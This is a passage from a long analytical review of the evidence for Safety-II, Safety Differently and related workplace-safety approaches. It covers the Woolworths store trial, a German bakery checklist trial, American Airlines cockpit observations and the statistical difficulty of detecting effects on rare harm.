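If Oberg compared the workshop group with the control group, the result would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect size would run from about −0.1 to 1.8, so the data would be compatible with no effect or a very large one. A one-sided test for a fall would give a p-value of about .035, close to the reported figure.

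The before-and-after test fits Oberg's description best, because the reported result is a reduction within one group. Its p-value of .02 is close to the reported .03, and a slightly different formula for d could explain the difference. The third comparison reproduces the reported p-value, but it would have been an odd choice, because it combines stores that kept their rules with stores that dropped them.

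It matters which test Oberg used, because a before-and-after test within the workshop group ignores the control stores. Suppose injuries fell by 1.3 per store in the workshop group and by 0.9 in the control group. The first fall could be statistically significant and the second not, even though chance could easily explain the 0.4 difference between them. To show that the workshop group did better than the others, the researchers would need to test the difference between the groups directly. Readers who hear only that injuries fell significantly in one group would naturally assume that it did better.

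The number of tests also matters, as in the Jönköping survey. If each of the three groups had a separate before-and-after test, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14 percent, and a standard correction would raise the reported p-value from .03 to .09. Woolworths also supplied data on other incidents and accidents, so there may have been more than three tests.

The lack of a reported fall in the local ownership group is also hard to interpret, because ten stores are too few to rule out a moderate fall or rise. It is somewhat reassuring that Oberg reports no increase in injuries in the 20 stores that dropped their paperwork. But some safety rules exist to prevent deaths, which are so rare in supermarkets that a year of data from 20 stores can't show whether those rules work.

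### How the researchers grouped the stores

Dekker writes that the researchers wanted to avoid "picking winners". They could easily have assigned store managers who were known to be open to new ideas and interested in their staff to the groups they hoped would do well. Instead, they began with 30 stores in a fairly small area, which had a mix of strong and weaker managers.

Oberg does not state that the researchers assigned the stores at random, and the stores appear to be grouped by location. The control group included both Calamvale stores, as well as Sunnybank and Sunnybank Hills. The workshop group included both Browns Plains stores, along with Park Ridge, Greenbank and Jimboomba, which are also on Brisbane's southern outskirts. The local ownership group included several stores much closer to the city centre, such as Annerley and Buranda. If the researchers had assigned each store at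 random, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance that all three neighbouring pairs (Calamvale, Sunnybank and Browns Plains) stayed together.

The trial may still have involved some randomisation. Dekker mentions looking for a way to assign conditions randomly to groups of comparable stores. The researchers could have formed three groups of neighbouring stores and drawn lots to decide which group got which treatment. This would have prevented them from favouring the workshop group and made it harder for control stores to copy stores in the other groups.

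However, this kind of draw randomises three areas instead of 30 stores, and each treatment gets only one area. Anything else that happened in an area during the year could look like an effect of its treatment. For example, a new regional manager might have persuaded the outer suburban stores to replace their old equipment. The injury data from the previous year help account for lasting differences between the areas, such as the size of the stores, but not for changes during the trial.

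### Attention, under-reporting and funding

Oberg considers two other explanations for the fall in injuries. One is that the stores improved because researchers paid attention to them. Oberg replies that the research activities were the same in all three groups, so attention should have had the same effect in each. That is a reasonable answer for the surveys, emails and observations. But only one group attended workshops, which the researchers also used to collect data, and this was the group in which injuries fell. The comparison would have been fairer if the control stores had attended three workshops on an unrelated topic.

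The other explanation is that the workshop stores reported fewer of their injuries. Oberg calls this plausible but says that no change in reporting was noticeable over the 12 months. It would have been difficult to notice, since an unreported injury leaves little trace, and there are several reasons to worry about it:

- In their comments to the researchers, one person objected to losing part of a bonus because of incidents that they might not have been able to prevent. If managers' bonuses depended on injury figures, they had a financial reason to keep them low. This presumably applied in all three groups, but the stores that dropped their paperwork also had less auditing.
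- Dekker writes that the researchers were ready to stop the experiment immediately if someone was hurt in one of the experimental groups. They can't have applied this literally, because 20 supermarkets are very unlikely to go a year without an injury. Still, a manager who had heard about it and enjoyed the new freedom would have had a reason to keep quiet.
- The workshops encouraged stores to stop judging themselves by bad events. This might have made people more honest, because a clean record mattered less, or it might have made them less careful about filling in the forms.

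The number of lost-time injuries also depends on what happens after an accident. If a worker with a strained back comes in the next day on light duties, the store may not have a lost-time injury to report. *Safety after neoliberalism* (Dekker, 2020) criticises companies for misusing light duties and recommends workers' compensation figures over the injury rates that organisations report themselves. That advice applies to the Woolworths trial, where the researchers relied on the company's own tracking system. They could have checked whether compensation claims fell as well.

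Woolworths and Dekker, Oberg's supervisor, both had reasons to hope that the trial would succeed. Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship, and Dekker had created the programme that the workshops taught. These interests do not make the result wrong, and Oberg included criticism of the company, such as a complaint that nobody came to fix a leaking cabinet for four days, during which a customer slipped. Registering a plan in advance that named the main outcome and the statistical test would have made these interests less of a concern.

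Oberg says the result does not prove that the intervention reduced injuries, but calls the intervention the likely explanation, which seems too confident. Injuries had been rising before the trial, and a bad year is often followed by a better one. Chance and changes in reporting are also serious possibilities, given only ten stores, an unnamed statistical test and no reported comparison with the control group.

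### A larger trial in a German bakery chain

A more recent trial shows that researchers can properly randomise the removal of rules. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) worked with a German bakery chain of 145 stores. Staff had many checklists to fill in, including some on which they recorded whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked employees and managers which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The company then removed the two worst from a randomly chosen half of its stores.

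Sales rose by 2.7 percent in those stores, and store managers became much less likely to leave. Staff reported more trust and commitment. There was no sign that they wasted or stole more, and undercover shoppers rated the service no worse. But unskilled workers became more likely to leave, possibly because the checklists had given them useful structure.

These findings make the Woolworths surveys easier to believe, since staff in both companies seem to have responded well when their employer trusted them more. They are weak evidence about injuries, because the bakery results mainly concern sales and staff turnover. The bakery chain also removed only two checklists, which its own employees considered a poor use of time, whereas Woolworths let stores drop everything that was not a legal requirement. After the trial, the bakery chain abolished one checklist everywhere and brought back the other.

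The bakery trial also suggests that it matters which stores take part. Before the draw, regional managers picked out the stores they expected to benefit, about half of the total. Sales rose by 5 percent in those stores and did not change in the rest. Friebel and colleagues had registered their interest in these predictions in advance, so they are unlikely to have found this pattern by trying many ways of dividing the stores. If the effect on safety varies as much between stores, ten supermarkets on the edge of Brisbane are a poor guide to what would happen in the rest of the company.

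### How people retell the trial

Most people who know about the Woolworths trial probably heard about it from Dekker. The trial was one of three stories in *Safety Differently*, a free half-hour documentary released on 10 October 2017. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Safety Differently The Movie reviewed* (2017) welcomed the film because the movement had long needed case studies and experiments showing how its theory would work in practice.

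Dekker's description of the film, quoted in Safetyrisk.net's *Safety Differently–The Movie*, differs from Oberg's report in important ways. Dekker calls the project a "randomized controlled trial" and says that Woolworths took everything related to safety out of a group of stores, told the managers not to hurt anyone, and saw injuries go down. But in Dekker's own book, "don't hurt anyone" was the rule for the local ownership stores, which had no workshops and for which Oberg reports no significant fall in injuries. The description combines one group's treatment with another group's injury result.

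According to the same description, one store in the group won the company's annual safety prize. This is weak evidence for the approach, because one of the 20 trial stores could have won by chance. If the prize depended on reported injuries, it would also have the same problems as the injury data.

The consultancy JMJ (2018) repeated the favourable account of the trial in a review of *The Safety Anarchist*. It described the trial as an attempt to improve safety by eliminating bureaucracy and praised its "excellent research rigor". It also repeated the claim that Dekker had kept the Hawthorne effect from contributing to the trial's success. However, the workshops gave one group more attention than the others, and JMJ did not mention that this was the group whose injuries fell.

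Dekker's 2020 journal article cites the "Woolworths Experiment" for a somewhat different claim, that regulators can stop asking companies to prove that they follow their own internal rules. The trial does support this, because regulators agreed to it and 19 stores gave up the safety pack. However, Dekker's source is *The Safety Anarchist*, which relies in turn on Oberg's report, dated 2016 in the reference list of the book's Portuguese edition, *O anarquista da segurança* (2023). The film, book, consultant's review and journal article all describe the same study.

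Dekker acknowledges in the same paper that successes of this kind "seldom meet criteria for published 'evidence'" because they come from practical experience. That is a fair explanation when a manager simplifies paperwork and notices improvements. It is less convincing for the Woolworths trial, which university researchers designed as an experiment with a control group and two years of injury data, so a journal could have assessed it like any other trial.

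In 2017, Safety on Tap's podcast page *The evidence is in less safety probably is more safety* reported that Oberg's doctorate was almost finished, but no thesis or peer-reviewed paper on the trial seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even without a paper, the researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing a table that lists each of the 30 stores, its group and its number of lost-time injuries in each of the two years. Anyone could then test whether injuries fell more in the workshop group than in the control group, and see how injuries changed in the ten stores where the only change was removing the rules.

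## Company programmes and their reported results

The Woolworths trial had a control group and two years of injury counts. American Airlines has published two white papers on its own Safety-II programme. The second covers the programme's first 100 observed flights and describes in detail how observers recorded what pilots did well. It has no control group or injury counts, and it does not establish whether flying became safer.

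### Recording what pilots do well

The airline set up its Learning and Improvement Team in 2018 and recruited the first members from the pilots who carried out its line operations safety audits, according to SKYbrary's *Trailblazers into Safety-II* (2023). In these audits, an observer sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight and records threats, such as bad weather, and the crew's errors. The new team also observes from the cockpit, but it records useful things the crew does and sorts them into learning, planning, adapting and coordinating.

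American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) covers 100 flights that the airline's team observed over the ten months to December 2019. The final dataset contains 2,052 behaviours of 27 kinds, such as sharing knowledge or asking the other pilot for help. About half were coordination and only 7 percent were learning, partly because learning is harder to observe than coordination, which observers can hear.

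Before analysing the data, the airline had four of its observers independently code two written reports of flights to check whether they classified the same behaviour in the same way.

| What the observers coded | All four agreed | At least three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | 52% | 100% |
| Category (learn, plan, adapt or coordinate) | 48% | 87% |
| Outside pressure on the crew | 30% | 57% |
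| Specific behaviour | 27% | 42% |

American Airlines calls this agreement surprisingly high, given that two of the four had been on the team for three months or less. It is better than chance, since four people guessing categories at random, but in realistic proportions, would all agree less than 10 percent of the time. But it is too low to put much weight on small differences between the counts. The team later wrote a codebook and trained new observers with it, after which only about 15 percent of their entries needed correcting.

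While cleaning the data, the team also deleted 110 entries because they only showed pilots following standard procedures. This makes sense if the aim is to study adaptation, but the dataset therefore can't show how much adaptation and procedures each contribute to a good flight.

The two most common pressures on crews were air traffic control and the weather. These were also the two most common threats across more than 3,000 of the airline's conventional audits. The new observers therefore found the same main hazards as the conventional audits, and added a description of how crews cope.

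### Does a higher count mean a better crew?

American Airlines was most interested in how the two pilots share the work. On each flight, either the captain or the first officer flies while the other monitors. Observers recorded more useful behaviours when the captain was flying. The airline describes this as possibly one of the first objective measures of cockpit culture at a major airline.

Some of the difference comes from how the team recorded the pilots' roles. It counted the captain as the pilot flying whenever the aircraft was on the ground, where 44 percent of all the behaviours occurred. The differences between the roles were smaller when the team looked only at the time in the air.

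In a survey of 102 pilots, 38 percent said the crew performs better when they themselves are monitoring, 14 percent said it performs better when they are flying, and 34 percent saw no difference. Captains in particular preferred monitoring, by more than five to one, because it left them free to watch the whole situation. However, observers recorded fewer useful behaviours when the captain monitored and the first officer flew.

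Perhaps the captains are wrong about when their crews do best. Or perhaps a higher count doesn't mean a better crew, since a pilot on a difficult flight has more to adapt to, and a pilot with little attention to spare may need to ask for more help. The airline could compare the counts with flight data to see, for example, whether crews with higher counts make fewer unstable approaches. It should do this before adopting the "resiliency metric" the team hoped to develop, because otherwise crews could score well just for having eventful flights.

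The team passed its examples to the pilots who train and check others, and to courses on human factors and leadership. The white paper reports no resulting change in incidents, flight data or pilots' performance. The team acknowledged this, writing that its big question was now "How has this data allowed AA to make changes that enhance safety?"

Zubowski (2022), in *Applying Lessons from Safety-II Proof of Concept in Line Operational Safety Audit*, argues that a true experiment isn't feasible in aviation because a mistake could kill people. That risk is a poor reason not to test what American Airlines does, which is to add examples of good practice to training, not to remove safeguards such as checklists. The airline could give the examples to a randomly chosen half of its recurrent training classes and compare how pilots from the two halves fly over the next year.

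Deaths are too rare to be useful as an outcome. In *Safety II White Paper*, written for the research organisation MITRE, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) report that the US Federal Aviation Administration achieved its goal of halving the rate of commercial aviation deaths between 2008 and 2025. Safety-II probably had little to do with this. Zubowski knew of only one published application of Hollnagel's ideas in aviation by 2022, the American Airlines programme. Coville and colleagues recommend Safety-II as a complement to the agency's existing methods.

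### Slow take-offs at Bogotá

The *Learning From All Operations* programme from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation offers better evidence that studying ordinary flights can make them safer. Its main idea is that airlines should analyse routine data as well as hazardous events. The foundation published a white paper for the programme in July 2021.

One argument for this is that incidents are hard to interpret without knowing what normally happens. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) gives the example of a sector of airspace where 30 percent of incidents occur in level flight and 70 percent in climb or descent. If aircraft there spend 90 percent of their time climbing or descending, level flight is nearly four times as risky per hour, even though it accounts for fewer incidents.

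The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) case study describes how an unnamed major airline investigated a crew's report that they had crossed the end of the runway at a very low height. The airline examined its flight recordings from Bogotá, where thin air and heavy aircraft make take-offs demanding. It found that low crossings had become more common around June 2016, shortly after it began using a different type of aircraft there. A Lufthansa captain drafted the case study with one colleague from the foundation and two from NASA.

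Analysts ruled out loading errors and bad weather data, then found that the aircraft was rotating (raising its nose to lift off) at an average of 1.8 degrees per second, instead of the 3 its manual specified. Even pilots who moved the controls as far as the manual recommended achieved only about 2.3. The cockpit had no instrument for rotation rate, so neither the crews nor their instructors could see the problem, and they had come to regard slow rotation as normal.

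Slow rotation used about 150 metres of extra runway, or roughly two seconds of travel at a typical speed of 155 knots. The airline's take-off calculations didn't allow for this. Most airports had plenty of spare runway, but at Bogotá an engine failure at the wrong moment could have caused an accident.

Retraining would have taken too long and might have introduced another risk. A few years earlier, some of the airline's aircraft had struck their tails on the runway after rotating too fast, and the airline had responded by teaching a more cautious technique. It therefore changed the take-off calculation instead. The airline added a margin for slower-than-average crews, which brought the extra distance to about 200 metres and would cover roughly 84 percent of take-offs. It could then calculate each take-off as if the runway were that much shorter, although this meant carrying less on some flights.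 Crossing heights improved from December 2016.

This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the case study shows the improvement in a chart without stating its size. The improvement is still easier to believe than the fall in cardiac arrests at Wishaw, because the mechanism is simple. An aircraft that takes off with less weight than the real runway allows should be higher when it crosses the runway's end. Crossing height is closely connected to one kind of accident, though it is not a direct measure of harm.

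It is less clear that Safety-II deserves the credit. The investigation began with a report of something going wrong, the team started from a defined hazard, and airlines already had to monitor flight data. The airline found a fault and corrected for it, which is what Hollnagel's Safety-I managers do. Studying ordinary operations helped mainly by showing how take-offs usually went, which explained the low crossings and let the airline work out how large a margin to add. The Flight Safety Foundation similarly concludes that airlines can learn from all operations without replacing their existing methods wholesale.

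The case also shows why success can be misleading. The aircraft rotated too slowly on thousands of flights that ended well, and pilots concluded from them that slow rotation was fine. An airline that had only asked its crews what went right would probably not have found the problem.

A conventional investigation by the French authority BEA later dealt with similar issues. After an event involving an Air France Airbus on 11 March 2017, BEA made recommendations about how the A340-300's take-off performance was certified, how much crews varied in their rotation technique, and how authorities used flight data. The case study doesn't name its aircraft, so it may concern a different type. If the type is the same, the airline that analysed its routine flights was already acting on the problem three months before the event.

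### Energy and construction

Outside aviation, companies that want to adopt these ideas have to be careful about where their information comes from. Cooper noted in 2020 that academics had written little about Human and Organizational Performance (HOP), and that most of the available information was on third-party marketing websites. These websites can help researchers find companies to study, but a company's headline figure can easily mislead. A construction firm whose injuries fall from 50 to 40 a year is no safer if the hours its employees work also fall from 5 million to 4 million, because the rate is still 10 injuries per million hours.

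One example, from the offshore oil industry, has been published academically. Zubowski describes research by Wahl and colleagues (2020, a different team from the one in Jönköping) on simulator training for people who hold tankers in position while they load oil at sea. The trainees practised the standard procedure for approaching and connecting, then dealt with changing wind and waves and with their own small errors. Their confidence in operating the system increased. However, confidence is subjective, and an overconfident operator could be more dangerous than a nervous one.

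Cooper also points to the Australian construction industry, which has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These measure what a company does to manage safety rather than how many people get hurt, and Cooper cites research that found they were rarely linked to safety outcomes. This is a useful warning for companies that want to measure their successes, but it is weaker evidence against Safety-II itself, because the indicators are much older than the theory and mostly track management processes, not how workers adapt.

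### What a safety department would do differently

Judging a company's programme requires knowing what adopting Safety-II would change. Provan and colleagues give the most practical answer, starting from what safety professionals already do. They use a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, which found 22 tasks that more than 60 percent of respondents performed in every country, including checking compliance, writing procedures, inspecting sites and investigating accidents.

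Provan and colleagues argue that this work easily becomes reactive, fragmented and defensive. Safety staff are under pressure to close actions faster than they open them, so they avoid questions that might lead to more work. For example, recording that a worker broke a rule is simpler than asking why the rule was hard to follow.

In an approach called guided adaptability, a company develops four capacities: anticipating trouble, keeping spare resources for it, sharing information between departments, and learning before an accident happens. Safety staff spend more time watching ordinary work, with the aim of understanding it rather than checking compliance.

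Suppose an electricity company's repair crews often work without the second truck that the procedure requires. Under centralised control, a safety adviser would record the breach and remind the crews of the rule. Under guided adaptability, the adviser would go out with a crew, learn that the depot has too few trucks on stormy days, and find out how the crew decides which jobs are safe with only one truck. The adviser might then persuade the company to rent more trucks in winter and to write down which jobs must wait for a second truck even under pressure.

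The second approach is clearly more informative, and in this example it would probably make the crews safer. But it takes more of the adviser's time, and a company with a fixed budget would have to cut some inspections or investigations to fund it. Provan and colleagues describe the new approach as building on the old one, and so avoid the question of what to cut.

Their paper is a proposal that they did not test in a company. They say there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety outcomes under the current approach. That weakens the case for leaving safety departments as they are, but it doesn't show that redesigning them would work better.

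### Cooper's critique

Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* is a broad attack on Safety-II, HOP and Safety Differently. Its most important claim is that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether these approaches reduce injuries. Cooper relies largely on two reviews. Patriarca and colleagues (2018) covered 472 publications on resilience engineering, and Cooper reports that none demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Pillay (2017) covered 46 publications on safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of whether the approach works were "entirely missing".

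Cooper's second claim is that these movements have no methods of their own. HOP programmes use briefings before a job, pauses during it, observation by colleagues, compliance checks and debriefings, all of which are older than HOP. Job analysts have also studied the difference between planned and actual work since the 1960s. If a company's injuries fall after it adopts HOP, these familiar practices may be the reason. The paper's summary, as reproduced in the British Library's record, goes further and says that nothing is new, but in the paper itself Cooper makes an exception for FRAM. Safety-II could also change what people look for without changing the method. The American Airlines observers used an existing audit format, but the first of them needed about six months to stop looking mainly for errors.

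People might take the critique to mean that the propositions of Safety-II can't be tested. Cooper says something different, that they are untested, and that researchers could use many experimental designs to test them. Some of the propositions are vague enough to make this difficult. "Safety is the presence of positives", for example, can't be tested until someone specifies which positives to count. (Leveson has a related objection, that nobody can say what "going right" means for safety without first defining what going wrong means.)

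Some of Cooper's own evidence is weak. Cooper suggests that focusing on failure may have prevented almost 120,000 deaths among American workers in 2019. Injuries killed 5,333 of about 125 million workers that year, and Cooper calculates that as many as 125,000 could have died if only 99.9 percent had stayed unharmed. But the 99.9 percent figure is an illustration, and nobody has shown that one worker in a thousand would die each year without the focus on failure, so the calculation doesn't estimate lives saved.

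Another example comes from deep-sea fishing, where skippers who make all the decisions themselves keep fishing in increasingly dangerous conditions. Cooper cites research in which formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents, and calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action. It is good evidence for formal safety structures, but the skippers weren't following a Safety-II programme, and hardly anyone who recommends studying everyday work thinks a captain should have unlimited discretion in a storm.

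Cooper works for BSMS, a safety consultancy, and declares no competing interests. Cooper praises behaviour-based safety, in which colleagues observe and correct one another's conduct, as one of the most successful approaches in safety science, and presents HOP as partly a reaction against it. Cooper is therefore a participant in a commercial and intellectual rivalry, as are some people on the other side. According to Cooper, Dekker trademarked the term "Safety Differently", and American Airlines mentions that Provan was working with the safety consultancy Forge Works by December 2020. These interests are a reason to prefer studies by people with less at stake, though they don't settle who is right.

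### Whether the claim of no evidence still holds

Cooper's paper appeared online in October 2020 but not in a journal issue until August 2022, so people who cite it as a 2022 paper may think its survey of the evidence is more recent than it is. Whether its main claim still holds depends on how broadly one interprets that claim.

Two studies published in 2026 provide peer-reviewed evidence on whether aspects of these approaches work in practice, so the broadest form of the claim, that no such evidence exists, is no longer true. Friebel and colleagues' randomised trial in German bakeries tested one aspect of Safety Differently, the removal of paperwork, and found benefits for sales and staff trust. Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues' controlled study of Learning from Excellence found no significant effect on safety culture, which is also evidence about whether the approach works.

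The claim was too strong for health care even in 2020, because the Wishaw study of cardiac arrests had appeared in 2017. However, that project made many changes at once.

Cooper was mainly concerned with injuries to workers, and none of these studies provides a counterexample on that point. The bakery trial didn't focus on injuries, and although the Woolworths trial measured them, there seems to be no peer-reviewed paper on it.

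Cooper suggests that researchers could fill the gap by collecting several years of injury data from more than 30 companies, before and after some of them adopt the new approach, and matching the adopters with similar companies that don't. The study would be large but feasible. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in injuries, researchers would need about 355 injuries in the comparison group during follow-up, assuming that injuries occur independently and both groups work the same number of hours. If each group had 15 companies averaging 20 lost-time injuries a year, reaching that number would take about 14 months. In practice it would take longer, because injury rates differ between companies and change for reasons unrelated to the new approach.

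## Why cause and effect are hard to establish

Cooper's proposed comparison would need several hundred injuries to detect a 20 percent fall. Most Safety-II programmes have involved one ward, one unit or a handful of shops, where serious harm happens a few times a year, so even a well-run study would often be inconclusive. A larger study would still have to deal with changes in what staff report, which these programmes can cause, and with the fact that several things usually change at once.

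### Rare harm

Suppose sites in one group average *a* injuries per year without a programme, and sites in another group average *b* with one. The two averages will differ by chance even if the programme does nothing. If injuries occur independently, the variance of a site's yearly count roughly equals its average. With *n* site-years (one site observed for one year) in each group, the standard error of the difference is therefore √((a + b)/n).

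Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The formula is standard in public health. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial from rural Ethiopia, used it.

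| Injuries per site per year without the programme | With the programme | Site-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | About 8 |
| 2 | 1 | About 24 |
| 2 | 1.4 | About 74 |
| 2 | 1.8 | About 745 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | About 4,700 |

If the Woolworths stores averaged two lost-time injuries each a year, a one-year comparison between two groups of ten stores could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 70 percent. The last row might describe a fatal accident that happens once a century at each site. That comparison would need 4,700 sites in each group, and few countries have that many hospitals in total.

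These figures are too low, because they assume that all sites are equally dangerous to begin with. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a version that allows for differences between sites. It uses *k*, the standard deviation of the sites' underlying rates divided by their average, and *y*, the number of years for which researchers follow each site:

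sites per group = 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(a + b)/y + k²(a² + b²)] / (a − b)²

Suppose that k is 0.5, so that among sites averaging two injuries a year, underlying rates of one and three are both ordinary. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.4 injuries a year with one year of follow-up then takes 108 sites per group instead of 74. Five years of follow-up reduces this to 49, but even unlimited follow-up would require 34, because extra years reduce only the chance variation in each site's count, not the risk that one group happened to get the more dangerous sites. For the once-a-century accident, differences between sites add only about ten sites to the 4,700, because chance variation is so much larger.

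The same problem affects trials that count patients. Patients on one ward share nurses, equipment and habits, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each extra patient adds less information than a patient from a new ward would. Rutterford and colleagues measure this similarity with an intracluster correlation, ρ, and divide the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per ward, to get the equivalent number of independent patients. In a trial with 12 wards of 500 patients each and a ρ of 0.02, the 6,000 patients provide only as much information as about 550 independent ones. Data from before the trial help a lot, because they let researchers allow for wards that were always more dangerous.

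Researchers can study rare harm if they have enough patients. The protocol *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes a stepped-wedge trial in maternity care designed to detect a fall from 1 to 0.75 percent in its main outcome. The plan assumed at least nine sites, each with at least 4,000 deliveries a month, over 20 months, or about 720,000 deliveries in total.

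Most companies have only their own injury figures. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the usual American measure, which counts injuries per 200,000 working hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. If a workforce of that size has one injury in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries the next year, the manager has no reason to think anything has changed.

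Hallowell and colleagues conclude that companies should not use the rate to measure the effect of safety interventions. That is right for a company tracking its own rate, but too pessimistic for a trial that combines many sites and has a control group. They also analysed records from ten construction companies and attributed 96 to 98 percent of the changes in the rate to chance. They report that these records cover 3.26 trillion working hours over 15 years, which must be a mistake, because that would take more than 100 million full-time workers. Their confidence intervals don't depend on that dataset.

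Injury rates and deaths were not associated in the same data, although there were so few deaths that a weak association would be hard to detect. If the two really are unrelated, even a convincing fall in injuries after a Safety-II programme would be little evidence that the programme prevents fatal accidents.

### Reported incidents and actual harm

Suppose 100 patients on a group of wards are harmed in a year and staff report 30 of the cases. The hospital then starts a programme that makes staff less afraid of blame. Harm falls to 80 cases a year, but staff now report half of them, or 40. Harm has fallen by a fifth, but because reports have risen by a third, someone who judged the programme by incident reports could conclude that it had made care less safe.

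Changes in reporting can also hide a rise in injuries. If a company pays bonuses for low injury figures, injuries might rise from 100 to 110 while the share that staff report falls from 30 to 20 percent. The company would then record 22 injuries instead of 30 and conclude that safety had improved.

Safety-II programmes are especially prone to this problem because they are likely to change the number of incidents reported, whether or not they change the amount of harm. According to Birkeli and colleagues, staff often fail to report incidents because of shame and blame, too little visible action afterwards, and poor communication about errors. Praise schemes, team discussions and blame-free investigations are all meant to change at least one of these.

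*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) draws mainly on almost 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals in England sent to a national database. Hospitals sent about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone. The number grew because hospitals had taken up the system, not because of a sixteenfold rise in danger to patients.

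Reporting rates were higher in hospitals whose staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (correlation 0.26) and lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). They had no significant association with mortality. The study supports Howell and colleagues' conclusion that reporting rates are a poor way to judge how safe a hospital is. It doesn't show that reports are worthless, because these correlations are weak and hospital mortality depends on much besides safety incidents.

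Researchers can largely avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that someone records regardless of how staff feel about reporting, such as hip fractures on X-rays, infections confirmed by a laboratory, or compensation claims. They can also ask clinicians to review a random sample of case notes without telling them which notes come from wards with the programme. This costs more than counting reports, which is probably the main reason small projects don't do it.

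### Other reasons for improvement

Workers may be more careful when researchers, managers and trainers take an interest in them, whatever the training contains. This may have happened in the Woolworths workshop stores. The improvement would still be worth having if it lasted, but a cheaper programme could have produced it, and it would not be evidence for the theory behind the workshops.

Organisations also tend to start safety programmes after a bad year, and a bad year is usually partly bad luck. If 100 identical sites each have an underlying rate of four injuries a year, about 11 of them will have seven or more in a given year by chance, and those 11 will average 7.8. If head office then gives those sites a safety programme that has no effect, they will still average about four injuries the next year. This effect, called regression to the mean, can therefore cut recorded injuries by almost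 half without any real improvement in safety. It could have contributed to the results at Wishaw, where the pilot ward was chosen because of its high cardiac arrest rate. Long records from before the programme help to account for it, as does a control group chosen because it had an equally bad year.

Sometimes safety is improving at all hospitals, a pattern that Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call a "rising tide" in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. People tend to develop a safety programme when concern about a problem is already growing, and the same concern leads other hospitals to act in their own ways. Researchers who run a before-and-after study then attribute the general improvement to the programme.

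A controlled study can lead to the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues describe the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a multi-part hospital safety programme that ran from 2007 to 2009. Nurses monitored patients much better by the end, but the control hospitals improved just as much. National campaigns were already encouraging every hospital to make similar improvements. The control hospitals weren't copying the programme, because the evaluators chose them afterwards and they could not have known they were controls.

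The MERIT trial randomly assigned some hospitals to introduce emergency teams for deteriorating patients. Cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams and by 1.41 in the others, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had expected about 26 such events per 1,000 admissions, based on an earlier study, but the hospitals had only about 7 when the trial began, which left much less room for improvement.

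Supporters of a programme could use the rising tide, a general improvement across hospitals, to excuse any disappointing result, so Chen and colleagues say what evidence that explanation requires. The best evidence is data showing that hospitals outside the study improved too, and it also helps if the improvement began before the programme did. Some interventions succeed despite a rising tide. In a study of training for surgical teams, mortality fell by 7 percent a year in the control group, and the trained teams still did significantly better.

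### Knowing what the intervention was

Safety programmes usually combine several interventions, as at Wishaw, and a trial of the whole programme measures only their combined effect. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether Safety-II works than for a hospital willing to copy the whole programme.

A factorial trial can separate the effects of two components by testing every combination of them. Oberg had three of the four combinations at Woolworths. Every site in a factorial trial provides data on both components, so it needs fewer sites than two separate trials would. With 40 stores in four groups of ten, researchers could compare the 20 that held workshops with the 20 that didn't, and the 20 that dropped their rules with the 20 that kept them. This works best if neither component changes the effect of the other.

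Local adaptation also makes an intervention's effect hard to measure. *How to study improvement interventions* (Portela, Pronovost and colleagues, 2015) reports one criticism of trials, that their methods largely assume a stable, well-defined intervention, whereas improvement programmes change as people learn. The huddles in Jönköping, for example, went from daily to twice a week. An average across many such wards combines results from different versions of a programme, so it could hide the benefit of a good version if most wards ran a poor one.

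It makes more sense for researchers to fix the programme's purpose and let its form vary than to make every ward do exactly the same thing, because the theory being tested is about the value of adapting to local conditions. A protocol could require each ward to discuss one ordinary case a day and test one change a month, and let staff choose the time, the place and the questions. Researchers would record what each ward did. Their main result would be the effect of asking wards to adopt the programme, which is what a hospital director can decide to do.

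Vague concepts also make cause and effect harder to establish. Iflaifel and colleagues list descriptions of resilience from health care research that vary a good deal, though they consider them broadly similar. One study describes resilience as an organisation's ability to remain true to its core values, another as the ability to catch errors and "bounce back" from them, and a third as the capacity of a health system to keep meeting people's needs during a major disruption. A hospital could easily do well on one of these and badly on another. If a trial fails, supporters can say that it measured the wrong kind of resilience, or that the wards weren't really practising Safety-II. Sometimes they will be right, but they need to say what would count as Safety-II before they see the results.

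### The measurement paradox

Verhagen and colleagues see a paradox in judging Safety-II by adverse events, because it aims to strengthen abilities, and an ability is only a potential. A hospital can be good at responding to emergencies in a year that has none, or be bad at it and still avoid adverse events by luck. They suggest borrowing methods from education, where assessors judge people's competence without waiting to see how their careers turn out.

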